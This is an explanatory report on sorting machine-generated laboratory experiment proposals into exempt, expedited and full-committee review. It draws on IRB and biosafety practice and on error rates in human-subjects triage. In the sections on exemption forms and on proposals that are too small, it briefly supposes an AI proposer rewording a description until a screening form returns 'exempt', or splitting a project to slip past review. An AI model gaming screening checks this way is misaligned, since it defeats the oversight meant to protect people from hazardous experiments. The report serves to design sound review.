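# Risk-tiered review of machine-generated experiment proposals

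## What is risk-tiered review, and why consider it for machine-generated experiments?

Risk-tiered review is a way of deciding which experiments may go ahead when a committee cannot read every proposal closely. A proposal describes an experiment, or a bounded set of experiments, that somebody wants permission to run. A person or software sorts each proposal by the harm the work could do. Low-risk experiments run after a quick check, a single reviewer handles medium-risk proposals, and the committee reviews the rest. Universities have long sorted research on human subjects in this way, and biosafety committees and US medical-device regulators use related schemes. The method has a new use now that AI systems can write proposals much faster than a committee can review them.

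### What a review body does

Three kinds of committee oversee most biomedical research at US institutions. Institutional review boards (IRBs) cover research on people, institutional biosafety committees cover biological hazards, and a third kind covers research on animals. In its *Request for Comment* on a draft biosafety policy, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) calls them the "three foundational pillars" of institutional oversight. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, IRBs review the ethics and safety of studies such as clinical trials, and most are at universities.

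Reviewers read a written description of the experiment before it starts, consider what could go wrong and for whom, and then approve it, ask for changes or refuse. At Stanford University, for example, a laboratory needs the biosafety committee's approval before it starts work with infectious agents, or with recombinant DNA that the federal guidelines do not exempt, and must keep that approval for as long as the work lasts. The lead researcher is responsible for making sure the work follows the protocol, so the committee relies on the laboratory to do what it described.

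None of this depends on who thought of the experiment. Some AI systems only make suggestions. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) describes an arrangement in which scientists choose which experiments to pursue while the AI keeps a record linking each result to its hypothesis. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) distinguishes assistants and software agents, which need not handle anything physical, from self-driving laboratories, which select, run and analyse physical experiments in a closed loop. The proposer and executor can even belong to different companies. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* covered a collaboration in which Ginkgo Bioworks' robotic laboratory ran designs from OpenAI's GPT-5.

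A dangerous experiment is equally dangerous in all of these arrangements, so it needs review even when the AI takes no action itself. The number of proposals to review may differ, though. Where a scientist has to choose each suggestion and submit it under their own name, the committee may see far fewer suggestions than the system writes. A closed loop has no such filter. Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden built a system that recommends yeast experiments, evaluates the results and refines its next questions. Even there, the senior author said that human scientists remain essential for ethical oversight (Wik, 2026, *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*).

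### The three tracks

A track is a route that a proposal can take to approval. Triage is the step that assigns a proposal to a track, and the screener is the person or system that performs triage.

On the **exempt track**, someone checks that the proposal fits a listed low-risk category. If it does, the experiment may run without a review of its merits. On the **expedited track**, one person or a small subgroup reviews the proposal on the committee's behalf; biosafety rules call this delegated review. The rest of the committee may hear of the review only afterwards. Under Texas A&M University's *IRB Meeting Preparation* (2024), for example, members learn from the meeting agenda which studies have gained expedited approval.

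In **full committee review**, members discuss a proposal and decide on it at a convened meeting. Utah State University's *Meetings of the Convened IRB* sets the quorum at more than half of the voting members. Committees also need a mix of people, including someone whose main concerns lie outside science, which makes a meeting harder to arrange than a reading by one expert.

Waiting times follow the same order. Indiana University compares its own performance with medians from AAHRPP, the body that accredits human-research programmes. Those median times from submission to approval are 42 days for a new study that goes before the full board, 18 days for an expedited study and 10 days for an exemption.

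The division of work between the tracks varies widely by institution. At the University of Colorado Colorado Springs, 61% of reviews were exempt, 27% expedited and 2% full board, according to UCCS's *IRB Data for Fiscal Year 2025* (2025). The rest were withdrawals, referrals elsewhere and projects that needed no such review. Larger research institutions use full-board review much more. In AAHRPP's 2021 figures, the median academic organisation had 662 active studies under expedited review and 225 under full-board review, and had made 290 exemption decisions in the preceding year.

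### The capacity problem

A committee that meets *m* times a month and can discuss *k* proposals at each meeting keeps up only if the number of proposals arriving each month, *V*, is no larger than *m* × *k*.

Reported values of *k* range from a handful to a few dozen. Egyptian committees averaged 3.8 proposals per meeting of about two hours, according to the survey *Identifying structures, processes, resources and needs of research ethics committees in Egypt*. Boards at Northwestern University averaged between 15 and 28 submissions per meeting, according to the trade article *Reduce IRB meeting length with even slate*. The value of *m* is usually about one. In *The readiness of the Asian research ethics committees*, a survey across several countries, 65% of respondents reported monthly meetings and 8% reported weekly ones. The University of Maryland, Baltimore County, holds about five meetings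 per academic year, according to its *IRB Meeting Administration* (2025).

If 1,000 proposals arrive each month, a committee that meets monthly and discusses 20 proposals per meeting would need 50 months to clear one month's intake. Meeting weekly at the load of Northwestern's busiest board would raise capacity to about 120 a month, or about an eighth of the intake. At the Egyptian pace of roughly half an hour per proposal, 1,000 proposals would take more than 500 hours of meetings. With nine members in the room, that is full-time work for about 30 people.

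The figure of 1,000 is illustrative but not far-fetched. UCCS approved 152 new applications in the year, or about 13 a month. At Berkeley's A-Lab, robots make and test new materials and an AI agent proposes the next round. Sisson (2026) reported in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* that the lab iterates at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher. A hundredfold rise at UCCS would mean nearly 1,300 applications a month. The comparison is loose, since human-subjects boards do not review materials synthesis, and one approval can cover many experiments.

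Direct evidence of AI overloading a review body comes from grant applications, which are reviewed for merit rather than safety. NIH reported in the Federal Register (2025) that some investigators were submitting large numbers of applications, which could unfairly strain its review. In the same notice, NIH said AI tools had enabled investigators to submit more than 40 distinct applications.

With tiering, only a share *f* of proposals goes to the full committee, which can keep up as long as *f* × *V* is no larger than *m* × *k*. At the Colorado campus's 2%, 20 of the 1,000 proposals go to the committee and fill one agenda. Someone still has to give 270 proposals an expedited review and check 610 claims of exemption. If a fifth of proposals needed the committee, it would have 200 to review each month, which would take ten meetings.

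So tiering multiplies the number of proposals a committee can cover by a fixed factor, which is 50 in the Colorado case. A further tenfold rise in volume would overwhelm the committee again unless the screener sent up a smaller share. That creates a constant temptation to set *f* to fit the committee's agenda, when it should depend on how many proposals are dangerous.

### The two errors

A **hazardous proposal** is one that a competent full review would stop or change because of the harm it could cause. Sorting can go wrong in two ways.

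| The proposal is | What happens | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | A reviewer stops or changes it | Correct catch |
| Hazardous | It runs unchanged, whichever track it took | **False clearance** |
| Harmless | It runs after the lightest track it needed | Correct clearance |
| Harmless | It goes to a heavier track than it needed | **False referral** |

Someone can be injured if the screener clears a hazardous proposal. Referring a safe proposal unnecessarily takes time, including committee time that a hazardous proposal might have needed, so this error can also affect safety. If an overcautious screener refers everything, the committee has the same queue it had before screening.

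Two further quantities determine how often false clearances occur. The **base rate** is the share of all proposals that are hazardous. **Sensitivity** is the share of hazardous proposals that a screener or reviewer catches. If 10 proposals in 1,000 are hazardous, the base rate is 1%, and a screener that catches nine of the ten has a sensitivity of 90%. A proposal caught at triage then goes to a reviewer, who may still clear it.

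That last possibility is real, and the word "competent" in the definition matters. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* summarises a study by Lidz and colleagues of 104 reviews by 20 boards at large medical institutions. Half of the reviews did not compare risks with benefits. Among studies with more than minimal risk, 21% of reviews did not address ways to reduce it. Members may have left these topics undiscussed because they found nothing to object to, so the omissions don't prove that the boards missed hazards. Still, the findings make it hard to treat full committee review as a perfect standard for judging the lighter tracks.

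### Alternatives to tiering

**Reviewing everything** removes the risk that a screener lets a hazardous proposal skip review. The ethics committee at the Faculty of Tropical Medicine at Mahidol University in Thailand came close to doing this. *Is Your Ethics Committee Efficient?* reports that the committee exempted no study in 45 months and gave no clinical study an expedited review. Investigators whose new protocols needed a convened meeting waited about 30 days for a first reply, which is tolerable at human volumes. An institution can also add review panels, and UMBC plans to recruit a second one if its volume rises significantly. But institutions add panels one at a time, while a software proposer can multiply its output overnight. Texas A&M University places no limit on the number of agenda items, but a rule like that can prevent a queue only if reviewers give each item less attention.

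**One option is to slow the generator to the pace of review**, as NIH has done for grants. Under *Apply Responsibly* (2025), NIH accepts at most six applications per investigator in a calendar year and does not consider any that AI has substantially developed. Few people lose much under the cap, since only 1.3% of applicants exceeded six in 2024. Caps are easy to administer and understand, and they force a proposer to choose its best ideas, which might be useful for a system that produces hundreds of near-duplicates. However, they also delay or prevent useful experiments. A per-person limit is also hard to apply to an AI system, which can work for many investigators at once, and a proposer short of slots has an incentive to pack more experiments into each one.

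**Reviewers can approve bounded campaigns in advance.** A campaign is a series of related experiments in which each round's results shape the next, and a reviewer can approve its limits once instead of approving every round. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes a working example in Toronto, built around an instrument that separates and identifies chemicals. An expert approved the objective, the instrument method, the permitted samples and the number of injections, and separately switched the AI agent on. The agent then chose and ran measurements without further sign-off, once going almost eight and a half hours without a message from the researcher. Software refused an injection that the agent requested before the researcher had enabled execution.

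One approval thus covered 20 injections, but it came from a single expert and concerned measurements of a known dye-forming reaction. A committee that approves a campaign must accept everything the limits permit, which is much harder to judge in open-ended biology. The limits also have to be enforced. About 20 minutes after approval, the researcher raised the injection limit from 20 to 30 to measure more samples. The interface could not amend an approved campaign, so the change went directly into the campaign record, outside the approval workflow. That was harmless here, but a shortcut like this would defeat the scheme where the limits mattered for safety.

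**Monitoring without prior review** lets work start at once, with oversight afterwards. *Know Your Scientist* (2026) proposes that the hosts of biological AI models verify researchers' identities and institutional backing, then screen the model's outputs and look for suspicious patterns of use. For physical work, *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* (2026), from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, recommends containment standards for self-driving laboratories, with stop conditions that would halt an experiment for review. Monitoring creates no queue, and it can detect departures from the plan that would not be visible in a proposal. It is a poor safeguard on its own when the first run can cause the harm, such as by accidentally creating a more transmissible pathogen. The scheme in *Know Your Scientist* also depends on some prior review, because it relies on institutions that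 already vet their researchers, partly through biosafety and ethics review.

An institution could combine these approaches by capping submissions, approving campaigns through a tiered system and monitoring whatever runs. The case for tiering is strongest when volume is high, most proposals are plainly harmless and the dangerous minority can be recognised from the written description. The last condition is the hardest to establish.

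### Adoption as of December 2026

As of December 2026, no institution, AI developer or cloud laboratory (a facility that runs experiments for remote customers) appears to have announced a tiered review system built for AI-generated proposals. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because such companies could well sort incoming requests by risk under internal rules that have attracted no public attention.

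Existing checks are mostly software that tests whether an experiment will run properly or stay within set limits. AutoDNA, an AI-run molecular biology laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, simulates its instrument code before running it. Turner (2026) points out in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* that the simulation might catch an attempt to take a measurement before the sample is in the instrument, but that screening for biological misuse needs a separate assessment of the proposed work. AutoDNA's co-author Haibo Chen said that the laboratory would need a dedicated biosafety and biosecurity plan, including explicit steps for human authorisation. In a *Nature* commentary that Turner quotes, James Zou called for screening proposed experiments before anyone conducts them.

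A hackathon in April 2026 produced a proof of concept for such a screener. *Biosafety Cloud Lab Compliance Screener* (Gault, 2026) converts protocols from several cloud-laboratory formats into a common workflow and checks the whole experiment for biosafety, biosecurity and other triggers, because checking reagents or steps one at a time can miss risks that arise from their combination. The design in *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (2026) also includes software gates that limit what the equipment may do, and the paper states that institutional approval remains necessary.

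Existing committees still have jurisdiction over some of this work. A Stanford laboratory needs the same approval for a covered recombinant DNA experiment whether the idea came from an AI system or from the laboratory itself. Such committees could review more machine-generated experiments if NIH adopts its draft policy, which would extend its biosafety guidelines to all biohazards while cutting red tape for low-risk research.

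## What should count as one proposal?

A committee's workload depends on how much a single proposal can cover. An AI system that runs thousands of small experiments could submit each one separately, group them into batches, or describe the whole series at the start. This choice can change the review hours by a factor of tens of thousands, whereas tiering in the Colorado example reduced them by a factor of 50.

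### One project counted four ways

The collaboration between OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks shows how much the number of proposals can vary depending on what counts as one. GPT-5 designed mixtures for cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins with machinery extracted from cells instead of living cells. Ginkgo's robots prepared the mixtures, measured how much of a fluorescent test protein each one made, and returned the data for GPT-5 to design the next batch. The best mixture cut the cost per gram of protein by 40%. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), the project tested more than 36,000 mixtures over six rounds, using 580 plates (trays of 384 small wells).

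Suppose that one reviewer spends 30 minutes on each proposal, whatever its size:

| Unit of review | Number of proposals | Reviewer time |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 36,000 | 18,000 hours |
| Plate | 580 | 290 hours |
| Round | 6 | 3 hours |
| Campaign | 1 | Half an hour |

The top row equals about nine years of full-time work, for a project that took six months. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues count 480 plates and 29,527 mixtures in the six rounds and give the larger figures as project totals. Using the smaller counts would reduce the times in the first two rows by less than a fifth.

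A careful reviewer would spend longer on a campaign than on a mixture, but even a full working week on the campaign would take only about a seventh of the time needed to review every plate. Reviewing larger units also causes fewer delays. Scientific American reported that GPT-5 needed about an hour per cycle to analyse results and propose new experiments. If each of the six rounds had to wait for a monthly meeting, review could add up to six months, doubling the length of the project.

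### What the project checked before each run

Software validated GPT-5's designs before the robots ran them. OpenAI describes this as a test of whether the platform could physically carry out an experiment. According to Smith and colleagues, the software checked the plate layout, the controls, the number of replicates, the volumes and whether each reagent was in stock. Enough designs failed that the team generated twice as many as it needed. In the first three rounds, a second language model also critiqued the designs, acting as a lead researcher. In the last round, the team scored GPT-5's reasoning for scientific quality, using a rubric written by experts.

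The software's checks tested whether an experiment could run, not whether it was safe. They would have passed a dangerous mixture if its reagents were in stock and its volumes were permitted, and they should have rejected any design with an impossible volume, even a harmless one.

The validation also missed some errors it was meant to catch, and the team discovered only afterwards that two of the plates they had run were flawed. One plate exceeded the specified reaction volume. On the other, a unit-conversion bug left only glucose and ribose in each well. Scientific American describes what may be the same volume error, in which GPT-5 specified a negative amount of water and Ginkgo's technicians noticed but ran the experiments anyway at a slightly larger volume. That was harmless, but if the volume limit had been there for safety, the technicians would have overridden it on their own judgement.

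The narrow set of choices open to GPT-5 probably kept this project safe. Ginkgo staff wrote all the robot protocols, the test protein was a standard laboratory benchmark, and GPT-5 could only choose amounts from a list of reagents. The list therefore acted as a safety limit, although the team had built it to make designs executable.

### Approving a bounded campaign

A committee can set such limits deliberately by fixing the permitted materials, the range for each, the total quantities and the instruments. The proposer may then run any experiment within those limits but must return to the committee for review of any other.

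Drug regulators already approve manufacturing processes in this way. A manufacturer can propose a "design space", a region of process settings that it has shown will give acceptable quality. Under the international definition quoted by the Process Development Forum, moving within the approved region does not count as a change, while leaving it normally requires a new regulatory step. The precedent is imperfect because the manufacturer has evidence about the region before it asks for approval, whereas an exploratory campaign is run to gather that evidence.

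The limits must also account for interactions. Suppose two reagents are each safe up to 10 millilitres, but become dangerous when their combined volume exceeds 12. Separate limits of *x* ≤ 10 and *y* ≤ 10 would permit 10 millilitres of both, so the approval also needs the joint limit *x* + *y* ≤ 12. European drug regulators take the same approach where the acceptable range for one setting depends on another, according to *EMA´s Questions and Answers relating to Flexibility in Manufacturing Conditions*.

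The Toronto campaign that Liu and colleagues ran shows how software can enforce an approval:

1. Researchers prepared 28 wells by hand, 24 with reactions and four with controls, and registered them. The software would accept no other samples.
2. The agent drafted the limits, including a fixed injection volume, from an expert's requirements.
3. The expert approved them on a single card and enabled the agent.
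4. The agent chose a well. The software checked that the campaign was active, the well was allowed and not already queued, injections remained, and the method matched the approved one.
5. A service on the instrument's computer reserved the instrument, checked its own list of approved methods and ran the sample.
6. A background program detected the result and started a new turn, in which the agent interpreted the data and chose another well or stopped.

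The agent submitted 13 wells during its longest stretch without a message from the researcher, so separate approvals would have meant 13 interruptions.

The software refused or deferred 12 requests during the campaign. Most involved duplicates, a full queue or an instrument already in use. The agent never submitted an unapproved method or exceeded its injection limit, so the trial provides little evidence of how well those two limits would stop an agent that tried to.

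Liu and colleagues also describe their checks as "operational rather than chemical", meaning the software did not assess whether an experiment was hazardous. They suggest adding a chemical-safety assessment before a person approves the limits. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes a design whose limits would reject combinations of reagents that could react dangerously. That can work for known reactions, but a campaign may be looking for unknown ones.

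Tight limits on quantity may hinder research less than one would expect. Liu and colleagues replayed the Toronto data with different injection limits, and the agent found the best well in every simulated campaign that allowed at least eight injections. When it had enough injections for all 28 wells, it worked through the plate in order and didn't reach the best one until its 21st injection. The replay covered one plate, with at most three runs at each limit.

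### When the unit is too large

A broad campaign can hide a dangerous experiment among many harmless ones. Twenty reagents at five levels each give 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, possible mixtures. A reviewer has to reason about the extremes and the interactions, and can easily miss one dangerous combination when the description focuses on typical ones.

The choice of unit also changes the base rate. If three of the 36,000 mixtures were dangerous and sat on three different plates in the same round, the base rate would be one in 12,000 for mixtures, about one in 190 for plates and one in six for rounds, and the campaign as a whole would be hazardous. A claim that "0.1% of proposals are dangerous" therefore means little without a stated unit. Someone who screens campaigns rather than mixtures will meet hazards more often but must find them in much larger descriptions.

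The usual remedy is to narrow the permitted ranges until even the extremes are acceptable. This excludes some useful experiments, and it requires reviewers to know in advance which interactions are dangerous. If they don't know, they can approve one round at a time and use its results to set limits for the next. For the OpenAI and Ginkgo project, that would have taken only three hours of review on the assumption above, though the waiting time could have been much longer.

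### When the unit is too small

At the other extreme, some laboratory systems authorise individual actions. *PUDA* (2026), which describes software for connecting AI agents to laboratory equipment, suggests that an agent wait for human approval before higher-risk commands, such as those that heat a reactor or apply a voltage. A person can then stop a bad command, but might see only a request to heat something, with little indication of what the experiment is for.

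Proposals can be very small without overwhelming human reviewers if software approves the routine ones. Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code*, describe such a system for a trapped-ion experiment. The software simulates each script an LLM agent writes, checks every operation against preset limits, and allows the script to run if all of them pass. A script that uses an unlisted device goes to a human operator.

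This is a small-scale form of triage that only protects the hardware. The software does not judge whether a sequence of operations makes sense. It enforces combined limits, such as a cap on the total power of several channels feeding one beam, only if the operator has written them in. It also does not recheck settings left by earlier scripts, because an earlier review or the operator should already have covered them. This division of work is reasonable for protecting equipment but would be inadequate for experiments whose danger comes from combining them.

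A single transfer of a virus into fresh cells may be routine, but a long series of transfers can select for variants with new properties. A reviewer who saw only one transfer at a time might never find a reason to object. A proposer could also deliberately split a project so that each part qualified for the exempt track. There appears to be no documented case of this in an automated laboratory, so the concern rests on reasoning about how review works.

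Small risks can add up even without a harmful sequence. If each experiment has an independent probability *p* of causing a serious accident, the probability of at least one in *n* experiments is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A risk of one in 100,000 might look negligible to someone reviewing a single experiment, but over 36,000 experiments it becomes about 30%.

**Linking related submissions** helps reviewers spot harmful sequences of experiments. Each proposal would name its campaign, the materials it inherits and the earlier results it builds on. The reviewer then has to read some of that history, so small proposals save less time than intended. Links also depend on honest disclosure, unless the laboratory can match submissions itself, perhaps with software that tracks risk across steps. Matching is harder when the work is spread over several laboratories or customer accounts.

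**Cumulative totals** help with small risks that add up. A committee could cap the amount of a hazardous material, the number of transfers or the number of higher-risk runs across all linked proposals. Someone has to keep the count and choose a threshold, and harmless work will use up part of the allowance. Totals should also be tracked by laboratory or material, since a proposer could otherwise reset them by opening a new campaign.

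### Which changes should reopen review?

Campaigns usually change after they are first described. Partway through the OpenAI and Ginkgo project, staff bought reagents that GPT-5 had suggested and added them to its list. They also changed the plasmid (the loop of DNA that carries the test protein's gene) and how the cell extract was prepared. From the fourth round, Smith and colleagues gave GPT-5 access to the internet, a computer and a recent paper on the same problem. An approval based on the first round would have covered different materials and a less capable proposer.

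Animal research has a detailed rule for such cases. NIH's *Guidance on Significant Changes to Animal Activities* (2014) matches the level of review to the kind of change:

| Change | Review needed |
|---|---|
| Different species, objectives or lead researcher; more pain; effects on staff safety | The committee, through full review or a designated member |
| Different anaesthesia or experimental substances; more procedures per animal | An administrator applying a committee-approved policy, in consultation with a veterinarian |
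| More animals | An administrator applying a committee-approved policy |
| Corrected typing errors; new contact details | An administrator |
| Fewer animals | None |

By analogy, an expert could check new reagents against a policy the committee had already approved. Toronto's higher injection limit resembles an increase in animal numbers, so an administrator might have been able to approve it quickly.

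Replacing the AI model, or giving it internet access, is more like changing the lead researcher. If the limits exclude every dangerous experiment, a new model does not affect safety, because it can propose only what the committee has already accepted. Fresh review matters when the committee was relying partly on the proposer's judgement to avoid bad choices within the limits, as it often will be for broad campaigns.

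Under the simpler test in NIH's draft biosafety policy, any change that could affect the original biosafety assessment would need approval first, though minor amendments could take the expedited track. Approvals would last at most three years, after which the laboratory would have to submit a new registration for review. Expiry guards against a series of minor amendments that together transform a project. But three years is a long time for a system that can finish six rounds in six months, so an automated campaign might also need a limit on the number of experiments it can run before another review.

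Reopening review takes time. William & Mary's *Animal Program Veterinary Verification and Consultation* gives committee members two weeks to comment on a significant change or ask for full committee review. Three such pauses would add six weeks to a campaign. If trivial changes reopen review too often, proposers have a reason to request very broad limits at the start, or to change the record directly, as happened in Toronto.

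Amendment rules also need to cover limits that become stricter. In the trapped-ion system, the software keeps a record of the scripts it has approved. Wang and colleagues note that when an operator tightens a limit, those approvals remain valid until the operator cancels them by hand. A committee that tightened a campaign's limits after an accident would likewise have to withdraw approval from any experiments already waiting to run.

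## How do human-subjects committees sort studies, and how often do they sort them wrongly?

For decades, US institutions have exempted some studies of people from review and sent others to a single reviewer or a full board meeting. Researchers have checked some of these decisions against the federal rules. In the most direct check, ten of the 60 studies that boards had exempted should have been reviewed. The boards were right much more often about the studies they had sent to either kind of review.

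### The rules for each track

The tracks come from *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) regulations usually cited as 45 CFR 46. Twenty federal departments and agencies follow their core, known as the Common Rule. The agencies revised it in 2017, and most of the changes took effect in January 2019.

Section 46.104 lists eight kinds of exempt research:

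1. Normal teaching practices in schools and similar settings
2. Educational tests, surveys, interviews and observation of public behaviour
3. Brief, harmless behavioural experiments on adults who agree to take part
4. Reuse of personal data or biological samples, under certain conditions
5. Federal studies of public benefit programmes
6. Taste tests of wholesome food
7. Storage of identifiable data or samples for later research, if people gave broad consent
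8. Later research on such data or samples, also under broad consent

Some of these exemptions depend on a "limited IRB review". The University of North Texas's *Exempt Research Categories* says that in this review the board's chair, or an experienced reviewer chosen by the chair, checks that the study adequately protects privacy and confidentiality. An exempt study can therefore still have a reviewer, but one who looks at only one kind of risk.

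Expedited review, under section 46.110, is open to studies that pose no more than minimal risk and use only procedures on a list that HHS published in 1998. GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) explains minimal risk as harm or discomfort no greater than people meet in daily life or in routine medical and psychological examinations. Minor changes to approved research also qualify for expedited review. One experienced board member can approve the study or refer it to the convened board, but only the convened board can reject it. The convened board also reviews studies that pose more than minimal risk, along with many trials of experimental drugs and devices, and reviews them again at least once a year.

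The revised rule favours the lighter track in doubtful cases. According to a summary by the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), a board should presume that an activity on the expedited list carries minimal risk, and must justify any decision to treat it as riskier. This saves work when the presumption is correct, but when it is wrong, the reviewer who notices has to argue for caution.

### A survey and a blood draw

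Suppose a researcher wants to survey nurses about medication errors. The screener first asks whether this is research, meaning a systematic investigation designed to produce generalisable knowledge. A hospital that only wants to improve one of its own wards may need no IRB decision at all. If the survey is research, it can be exempt in any of three ways, which Northern Illinois University sets out:

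- The researcher records the answers so that nobody can readily identify the nurses.
- Disclosure of the answers would not expose the nurses to legal liability or damage their finances, job prospects, education or reputation.
- The answers are identifiable, but a limited IRB review finds the privacy protections adequate.

An anonymous questionnaire qualifies for the exemption on the first ground, even if it asks about serious mistakes. A named questionnaire about preferred shifts would qualify on the second. A named questionnaire about nurses' own errors would need the limited review, because the answers could lead to someone losing a job. If the respondents were 15-year-old hospital volunteers, the exemption would not apply, because it does not cover surveys of children (Cambridge Health Alliance, 2019). The study would go to expedited review if its risk was minimal, and otherwise to the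 full board.

The same questions can end up on any review track, depending on who answers them and how the researcher stores the answers, so a screener cannot sort a study from the questionnaire alone.

Drawing blood for research fits none of the exempt categories, but it is on the expedited list, within limits. Healthy, non-pregnant adults who weigh at least 110 pounds may give up to 550 millilitres in eight weeks, in no more than two draws a week. For children and other adults, the eight-week limit is 50 millilitres or 3 millilitres per kilogram of body weight, whichever is less.

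One reviewer could approve a study that took 60 millilitres of blood a week from healthy adults for eight weeks, a total of 480 millilitres. At 75 millilitres a week, the total would be 600, and the study would go to the full board. In patients with anaemia, even a single 60-millilitre draw would be too much for one reviewer to approve. If the laboratory instead used existing samples without identifiers, the work could be exempt, according to a guide from Ohio State University (2020).

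At Ohio State, the median review took 5 days for an exempt study and 30 for an expedited one, so a researcher who can present an expedited study as exempt saves nearly a month.

### Who may declare a study exempt?

The regulations do not specify who decides. HHS's Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), which oversees IRBs, recommends that investigators not decide alone, because they have a conflict of interest. They may also know the rules poorly. A 1995 letter from HHS gave the same advice and added that whoever decides should know the regulations well.

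This recommendation is not legally binding, and the guidance leaves room for automation. An institution may write a checklist of yes-or-no questions, or a web form, in which certain answers clearly show that a study is exempt. It may then let the investigator start work as soon as they file the form, before anyone else has read it. HHS mainly cares whether the procedure gives correct answers.

An AI system that writes proposals could fill in such a form too, and it would have the same conflict of interest. It could also reword a description until the form returned "exempt", without changing the experiment. Human researchers can do the same, but they have to spend time on each attempt.

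In 2015, the agencies revising the Common Rule proposed a federal web tool to determine whether a study was exempt. The final rule did not require one, partly because no such tool was in wide use, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Using an Automated Wizard to Process Minimal-Risk Research*. The Federal Demonstration Partnership, a group of federal agencies and the institutions they fund, built such a tool from OHRP's flowcharts and tested it at ten universities between 2014 and 2017. Investigators ran 542 cases through the tool, usually in less than 15 minutes each, and each university's IRB reviewed the same cases independently.

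The tool fully processed only 264 cases, or 49%. It flagged about 30% of all cases for further attention because they involved children, prisoners, or a teacher studying their own students, or raised similar concerns. It flagged another 120 because the answers suggested that the investigator had misunderstood what counts as "research" or a "human subject".

On the cases it did process, the tool agreed with the IRB 81% of the time, which leaves about 50 disagreements. The Association for Psychological Science suggests that the true figure might be as high as 94%, after excluding at least ten cases in which a university was stricter than the rules require and up to 23 in which investigators misunderstood the exempt categories. Excluding the strict universities is reasonable, but the misunderstandings should be counted, because a screener has to deal with confused applicants. That puts agreement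 at about 85%. All of these figures count wrongful exemptions and needless referrals together as disagreements.

The tool's most important weakness was in screening for sensitive information, such as drug use or crime, when the data could identify people, as in the earlier example of the named survey of nurses. In response, the developers sent such studies to the IRB and limited the tool to surveys, interviews, classroom research and reuse of data. They then began a second trial, which Temple University describes as comparing the tool's answers with those of IRB staff. The tool relies throughout on what the investigator enters, unlike a language model that reads the protocol itself.

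### How often do boards choose the wrong track?

Agreement with an IRB is a useful standard only if the IRB sorts correctly. In *Assessing the Quality and Performance of Institutional Review Boards*, Hall, Feske and colleagues (2020) tested this on 313 protocols that ten Veterans Affairs (VA) boards had approved. They used OHRP's decision charts to determine the proper track for each protocol, then compared it with the track the board had used.

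| Track the board used | Protocols | Agreement with the charts |
|---|---|---|
| Full board | 140 | 97.8% |
| Expedited | 113 | 93.8% |
| Exempt | 60 | 75% |

Ten of the 60 exempt protocols needed review, six by the expedited route and four by the full board. The other five mismatches on the exempt track were probably studies that did not count as human-subjects research and so needed no exemption.

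The three agreement rates reflect different kinds of error. A board that wrongly sends a study to a full meeting can only have been too strict, because no heavier track exists. A study wrongly placed on the exempt track has skipped one or two levels of review. The full board's near-perfect agreement rate is therefore weak evidence of how well boards spot danger, and the exempt track's rate is more directly relevant.

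Sixty protocols is a small sample. Ten out of 60 is 16.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 28% (Wilson's method). For the four that needed the full board, the rate is 6.7%, with an interval of about 3% to 16%. Both calculations treat the protocols as independent. If one or two boards made most of the errors, the intervals should be wider.

The protocols also date from 2010 and 2011, when the older Common Rule applied. The exempt categories are broader now, so some of the ten might qualify today. VA hospitals may not be typical. VHA guidance from the period of the older rule required a separate research committee to review exempt studies at the start and then every year, so a VA study that wrongly skipped the IRB still had some oversight.

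The most important limit is that Hall and colleagues tested whether boards followed the rules, not whether anyone was harmed. The ten protocols may be false clearances, but some were surely harmless.

Older data allow a rough estimate of how many of the ten a proper review would have changed. Bell, Whiton and Connelly (1998), in *Evaluation of NIH Implementation of Section 491*, surveyed more than 2,000 people involved in US human-subjects review. Investigators reported modifying 49% of protocols that went to the full board and 24% of those given expedited review. At those rates, proper review would have changed about three. Most of the changes would have been to paperwork, since 78% of the investigators who made modifications had changed a consent form and only 6% had changed the scientific design. The rates come from other institutions in the 1990s, and protocols that a board mistakes for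 exempt are probably milder than the average reviewed study. But the estimate suggests that well below one in six exempt studies had a serious hazard.

### Do different boards sort the same study alike?

Patel, Stevens and Puga (2013), in *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*, describe a study that 14 hospitals ran under the same standard protocol. Nurses used pocket cards to note small failures in routine care, such as a process that forced them to improvise. One hospital accepted the lead university's approval. The other 13 used their own boards, of which 11 gave the study expedited review, two sent it to a full meeting, and none exempted it.

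Two boards picked at random from the 13 would have chosen the same track 72% of the time. The 13 boards differed more from the lead university's board on consent. That board had accepted verbal consent, but 12 of the 13 wanted a signed form.

Agreement should have been unusually easy because the study was low-risk and the boards had help. The coordinators sent every hospital a template application based on the one the lead university had already approved, and they helped answer the boards' questions. The boards' decisions still varied somewhat. Since the documents were identical, either the two boards were too strict or the other 11 were too lax. All 13 may have been too strict, because the nurses reported anonymously and the study might have qualified for the survey exemption.

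Rosenfeld (2020) argues in *Institutional Review Board Assessment* that boards should at least be consistent, but that variation can reflect good judgement when the facts differ and the board explains its reasoning. For example, a hospital where supervisors put pressure on staff has a reason to look harder at a study of its nurses. Agreement between boards doesn't prove that they are right, since they can make the same mistake.

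Sometimes a board and its regulator disagree about how a study should be classified. Patel and colleagues describe a large project to reduce bloodstream infections in Michigan hospitals. The Johns Hopkins IRB treated the project as exempt. After the study had ended and its results were published, OHRP said that Hopkins and the hospitals should have obtained full IRB approval and patients' consent.

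### Overcautious sorting

Boards also make false referrals, often as a matter of policy. Bell and colleagues found that, for each kind of research that could be exempt or expedited, between 25% and 77% of IRBs routinely reviewed it more strictly than the regulations required. The share varied with the category and the number of studies the board handled. A strict policy protects the institution if a regulator later disagrees, and the researcher bears most of the delay.

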